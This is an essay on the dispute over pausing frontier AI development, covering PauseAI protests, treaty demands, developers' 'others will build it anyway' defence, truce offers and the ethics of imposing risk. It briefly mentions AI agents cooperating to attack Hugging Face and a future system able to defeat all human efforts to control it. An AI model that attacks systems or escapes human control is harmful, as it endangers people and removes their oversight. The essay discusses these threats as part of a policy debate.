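By the autumn the movement had turned to governments. Trazzi said in September that the protesters would ask San Francisco to step in because Amodei and Altman had asked for government help with pacing AI development and Washington had not answered. A city could at most make it harder for developers to work in their offices there, since they train their largest models in data centres elsewhere.

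On 14 November, about 150 people in San Francisco and others in around twenty cities called for a treaty between the United States and China. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* quotes Clémence Peyrot, who runs the French group Pause IA, as saying companies can't be trusted to guarantee people's safety. Trump rejected global regulation five days later.

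In *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), PauseAI accuses Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety testing report it had promised. There is good reason to doubt that a company that doesn't publish a promised report on time would keep a promise to halt its most profitable work.

Some advocates of an immediate halt think pledges can do harm. In 2023 they complained that praise for responsible scaling policies made a moratorium look extreme, because the policies seemed to offer an acceptable way to continue. A conditional pledge could have the same effect if people treated it as a substitute for a ban. This is less likely if the company also says publicly that it wants everyone to stop.

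### "Others will build it anyway"

Developers' main defence is that stopping alone would change little. If Alder stops, Birch probably builds a more dangerous model a few months later, and Alder has lost its influence over how the technology develops. Karnofsky took a similar position in *We're Not Ready* (2023), which he wrote before joining Anthropic. He said that if it were up to him the world would pause at once, but that he was less sure whether a partial pause would be good.

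Many critics accept this account of the competition. According to Enikos' *Stop The AI Race*, Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer who attended the November protest, said that if only Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI would take the lead, and if only the United States slowed down, China would. He concluded that only a treaty could prevent disaster.

Critics first reply that every developer, from the most careful to the most reckless, can excuse itself by saying that the others would continue without it. If five developers all reason this way, each may be right that its own withdrawal would achieve little, yet all five go on to build a system that they would jointly prefer not to build.

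This shows that developers who believe they are trapped should look for a way out together, though any one of them may still be right about the effects of stopping alone. *An easy coordination problem* asks why that should be so hard for Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who run four of the competing companies and have all warned of grave danger. The post is too optimistic, given the difficulties with antitrust law and with checking compliance in China, but the four men could still say publicly that they would accept a universal halt and ask governments to arrange one.

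The defence is also weaker for a leader than for anyone else, because a company that claims a lead of several months can't also claim that its stopping would make no difference. The fourth-placed developer may not delay the first dangerous system by stopping, but if the leader stops, that system arrives later by at least the length of the lead, and later still if the followers had been copying the leader's methods.

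Anthropic's belief in its influence creates a similar difficulty. The company says that rivals copied its first RSP within months. If it has that much influence, some rivals might also respond to its stopping. Anthropic could reply that competitors copy undemanding measures but would never give up their business. That is probably true of most of them, but it also limits what Anthropic can expect to achieve by example while it keeps developing AI.

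Some critics would object to a developer building such systems even if stopping would change nothing, because they hold the developer responsible for its own acts. In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and make faster progress. If only results mattered, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others do.

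A developer in Alder's position can liken its situation to George's, since it too expects a more careless rival to take its place. But George would be trying to slow the weapons work. Alder has to build the most capable models it can to stay ahead, so it resembles a George who accepts the job and then works as hard as his rival would have.

### The truce and the laboratory

Developers also argue that staying at the frontier better positions them to end the race. Karnofsky claims that a truce offer is most credible when it comes from the leader. This is persuasive up to a point, since rivals can easily dismiss warnings from a developer that is behind as envy.

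The critics reply that participating speeds up the race. Each strong model from Alder gives Birch a reason to hurry, attracts more investment and reveals something about which methods work. In the original example, Birch's model carried a 5 per cent risk, and Alder's presence reduced the total risk only if it cut that figure to below about 3 per cent. If competition from Alder first raised the risk from Birch's model to 6 per cent, Alder's good influence would have to halve it before the total risk fell.

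The argument about truces also depends on the leader offering one. A public promise to stop once every major developer has made the same promise would count as one, and Alder would lose nothing if the others refused. Trazzi and his fellow protesters asked for almost exactly this. Anthropic has offered to slow down under common rules, but not to stop if everyone else does. Its lawyers might fear that an offer to stop would be used as evidence in an antitrust case, though the company could reduce that risk by addressing it to governments.

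Finally, developers say that safety research needs frontier models because some dangers appear only in capable systems. For example, nobody could have studied how hundreds of agents would cooperate to attack Hugging Face by examining a model too weak to do it. Safety researchers with access only to old models might spend years on problems that no longer mattered and produce nothing useful to the companies still building frontier models.

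This is the developers' best argument for having frontier models, but a much weaker one for training the next model. Under the protesters' proposal, researchers would keep today's most capable systems and have more time and computing power to study them. They would need a stronger model only once they had run out of useful work on the existing ones, and developers who release several models a year have not come close to that point.

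Yudkowsky and Soares add that experience with weaker systems may not carry over to the first one that could defeat all human efforts to control it. Engineers usually learn from failures, but a failure to control that system would leave nobody to learn from it. If they are right, frontier research can reveal problems without ever showing that the next step is safe. Developers answer that the steps may be small enough for researchers to learn from each model what they need for the next.

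Another objection, raised by Hassabis, is that chips would keep improving during a ten-year moratorium, so a programmer at home might eventually have as much computing power as a data centre has now. This is a valid objection to any halt that covers only training. Supporters of a ban would need to limit chips as well, as MIRI's draft treaty does, and a permanent ban would have to keep those limits indefinitely.

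### Where the dispute is about facts, and where it is about ethics

Much of this disagreement would end if both sides had the same evidence. If evidence showed that Birch would slow down sharply when Alder stopped, Anthropic's reasoning would favour stopping. If somebody showed that a new method of building superintelligence was safe, Yudkowsky and Soares's case against building it would no longer apply. They and Amodei disagree mostly about how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone, and whether careful work by one company can change that likelihood.

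Trazzi and Peyrot both want the race to end, but they disagree about what a pledge would achieve. Trazzi thinks public promises would lead to an enforced halt, whereas Peyrot thinks only a treaty between states would work. This disagreement is also factual, and they could settle it by seeing what companies did after promising to pause.

Reichstadter's third demand is that Amodei explain why he believes he has the right to risk human lives, and evidence can't settle that question. A risk of 2 per cent, or one in a million, is still a risk that the company imposes on people who never agreed to it. On this view, better safeguards reduce the harm but don't give the company the right to proceed, and neither does a promise about what it would do if its rivals stopped.

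Taken literally, a rule requiring everyone's consent would forbid airports and power stations, so its supporters need to say whose agreement is enough. The 2025 statement calls for "strong public buy-in", which is vague but would at least take the decision away from the companies. A law passed by an elected legislature might be enough, though people in other countries would bear the risk without having voted.

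A conduct rule is hardest to defend when breaking it would save lives. Suppose Birch is about to build a system with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and Alder can prevent this by first building one with a 2 per cent chance. Under the rule, Alder must stand aside. Many people who dislike companies using competitors as an excuse would probably want an exception here, and anyone who refused one would have to defend accepting a much greater chance of catastrophe.

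Supporters of the rule can reply that no developer has been able to show it was in this position. Alder would have to know both risks and be sure that its system would stop Birch's from being built. That is a far stronger claim than saying it is more careful than Birch. Every company in the race has a reason to believe this stronger claim about itself, so the rule's supporters would not let any of them judge whether the exception applied.
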